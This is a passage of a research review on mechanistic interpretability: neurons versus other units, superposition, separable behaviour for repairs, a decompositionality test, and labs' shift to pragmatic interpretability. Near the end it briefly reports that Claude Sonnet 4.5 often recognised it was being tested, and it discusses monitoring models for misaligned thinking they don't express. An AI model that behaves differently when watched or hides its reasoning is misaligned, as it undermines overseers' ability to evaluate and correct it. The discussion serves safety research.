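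A loss increase of 2.9% is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as training computation increases. The Wikipedia experiments used a curve of the form loss = *αC*<sup>−*β*</sup>, where *C* is training computation. If *β* is 0.05, a model with a 2.9% higher loss performs like one trained with about 44% less computation. The pruned neurons do contribute something, and a rare failure might depend on these weak contributions.

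*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers further evidence against neurons from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most. Cammarata could reply that early architectures produced unusually messy neurons, as in InceptionV1. If so, whether neurons are good parts depends on the network's architecture, and an answer for one model may not hold for another.

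Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a typical well-trained transformer. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The stream also has a much greater need for compression. GPT-2 small has 48 neurons for every number in its stream, so the neurons can't all write in perpendicular directions. If she is right, a model's neurons can have distinct jobs and still interfere with one another when they write to the stream.

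### Readable parts and separable behaviour

Most of this dispute is about whether parts are readable, meaning that someone can say what each one does. But to repair a failure, an engineer has to be able to change the failing behaviour without changing anything else, which requires the behaviour to be separable. The neuron that writes "John" is readable, but the model uses it for two facts, so changing it to correct one could also alter the other.

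Suppose a model needs at least 4 units of evidence to answer "John". For the password tool, the John neuron supplies 3 units and a neuron for security software supplies 2. For the Gospel, the John neuron supplies 3 and a neuron for the Bible supplies 2. Switching off the John neuron makes the model get both facts wrong. Switching off the software neuron affects only the password fact of these two, but it also weakens every other fact that uses that neuron. An engineer who understands all three neurons perfectly still can't remove just one fact by deleting any of them.

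A finer change might work, such as adjusting the John neuron's incoming weights so that it no longer fires for password tools, much as cutting a single connection worked in the example with two outputs. Knowing what the neurons do helps the engineer find such a change and predict its side effects. For example, Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. An engineer who knows about the second mode can test the model on forecasts as well as geography after changing the neuron.

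Behaviour can also be separable when nobody can interpret the parts. The randomly scattered weights in *LACUNA* had no meaning anyone could describe, yet changing only those weights removed the planted email addresses with little collateral damage.

Even a clear description of when a part is active may not show whether it matters. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" became active, with similar descriptions and similar effects on the scores of output words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for numerical colour codes, and when the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

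They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one feeds into. The standard descriptions were therefore hardly better than guessing for choosing where to intervene. Tigges and colleagues use similar information to the extra material when they define a neuron's modes by its place in a circuit. That definition seems a better starting point for repairs than a list of the texts that activate the neuron.

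### Testing whether a network comes apart

The dispute over units doesn't settle how separable a given network is. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test for this, treating "neural decompositionality" as a property that a trained classifier may or may not have. The components in a decomposition are smaller copies of the network, one for each category, made by removing neurons or similar units. Each copy scores its own category, and the highest score decides the answer. A decomposition passes if it meets three conditions.

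1. On inputs near a decision boundary, the combined copies disagree with the original at most 10% of the time.
2. No two copies overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units in both copies divided by the number in at least one.
3. Every copy leaves out at least 30% of the units.

An input is near a boundary if the network's first choice is only slightly ahead of its second. The researchers use the 20% of inputs with the smallest lead, because a decomposition that works on easy inputs can still fail on close decisions.

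The second condition rules out trivial solutions. With one pruning method, the copies disagreed with the original on only 1% of these inputs, but they overlapped by up to 0.994, which made them nearly the same network, so the method hadn't separated anything.

To find better copies, Lee and colleagues generated extra inputs close to the boundaries and trained a mask for each category, without changing the network's weights. They tested a small version of BERT on two text-sorting tasks, and tested two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on a set of small photographs.

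| Network and task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, 14 encyclopedia categories | 5.2% | 0.363 | Pass |
| BERT, 4 news categories | 21.3% | 0.395 | Fail |
| ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, photographs | Above 10% when the copies were distinct | Within the limit with the same kind of mask | Fail |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be decomposed and vision models can't. This is too strong, since decomposition failed on one of the two language tasks. Even on the other task, the copy for the hardest category disagreed with the original on about half of the inputs near the boundary, and the other copies made up for this in the combined answer.

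The test also depends on how well someone searches for a decomposition. When the researchers started the masks from the largest weights instead of treating all units equally, the overlap on the encyclopedia task rose from 0.363 to 0.922 and the same network failed the test. A network may therefore fail only because the search missed a decomposition, whereas a pass shows that one exists.

Even the successful case is weak evidence of separate modules. Each copy kept half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would overlap by about 0.33, close to the largest overlap between any two copies in that case. In the pair with the largest overlap, just over half of the units in each copy were also in the other. So BERT can recognise each category with a different half of its units, but the halves are hardly more separate than random ones. This looks more like spare capacity than a set of parts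 with distinct jobs.

The definition is still useful because it lets researchers measure and debate separability. But the experiments didn't include a repair. Testing premise 2 would require correcting the same failure in networks that differ in decompositionality and comparing the collateral damage, as Wybitul and colleagues did with entanglement.

### Whether to keep looking for all the parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for mechanisms has absorbed a lot of talent and produced little. They regard AI models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour may not reduce to a few simple interactions between parts. A model can take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone can compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would work from the top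 down, trying to read and control patterns of activity spread over many neurons. This amounts to rejecting premise 2, because they expect to control behaviour without first taking the model apart.

Their objection is strongest against complete explanations. Researchers can sometimes find a mechanism for one behaviour, as they did for indirect object identification, even if their account of it is incomplete. The count of 286,000 neurons per token supports the doubt about complete explanations, but the small circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest that accounts of single behaviours can be much shorter.

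Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from seeking complete explanations, but kept studying models' insides. In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and that it now judges methods by their results on measurable tasks. The accompanying talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, begins with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers weakened the directions linked to this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. They needed some useful directions for this, but not a full list of the model's parts.

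Anthropic's team had long worked towards a full decomposition into interpretable components. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't express, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. Monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Root-cause work has grown because people investigating incidents like those at AISI need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

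These aims require less than full decomposition, because a monitor only has to detect a warning sign and an investigation only has to explain one kind of behaviour. But root-cause analysis still depends on finding causes inside the model or in its training, so Lindsey hasn't abandoned the first half of the argument for isolating failures. The team says its monitoring tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

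Cammarata still defends the larger project. He thinks researchers retreated from it because they believed networks were tangled, and that they can now study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. This would reduce the amount of work a full account takes, which is the main practical objection to it. A full account would also support the proof Somani wants, that a patch has preserved all the wanted behaviour on some set of inputs, because that proof requires knowing everything the changed part does on those inputs. A monitor for known warning signs can't guarantee that the behaviour is preserved, and methods that do well on today's test tasks may fail on a new kind of misbehaviour.

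The neuron results make this project more plausible, but describing most neurons is still far from predicting what a model will do. Tigges and colleagues can often predict when a single neuron will fire, while an engineer planning a repair has to predict how thousands of neurons will respond together after the weights change, including those that compensate for the loss of others.
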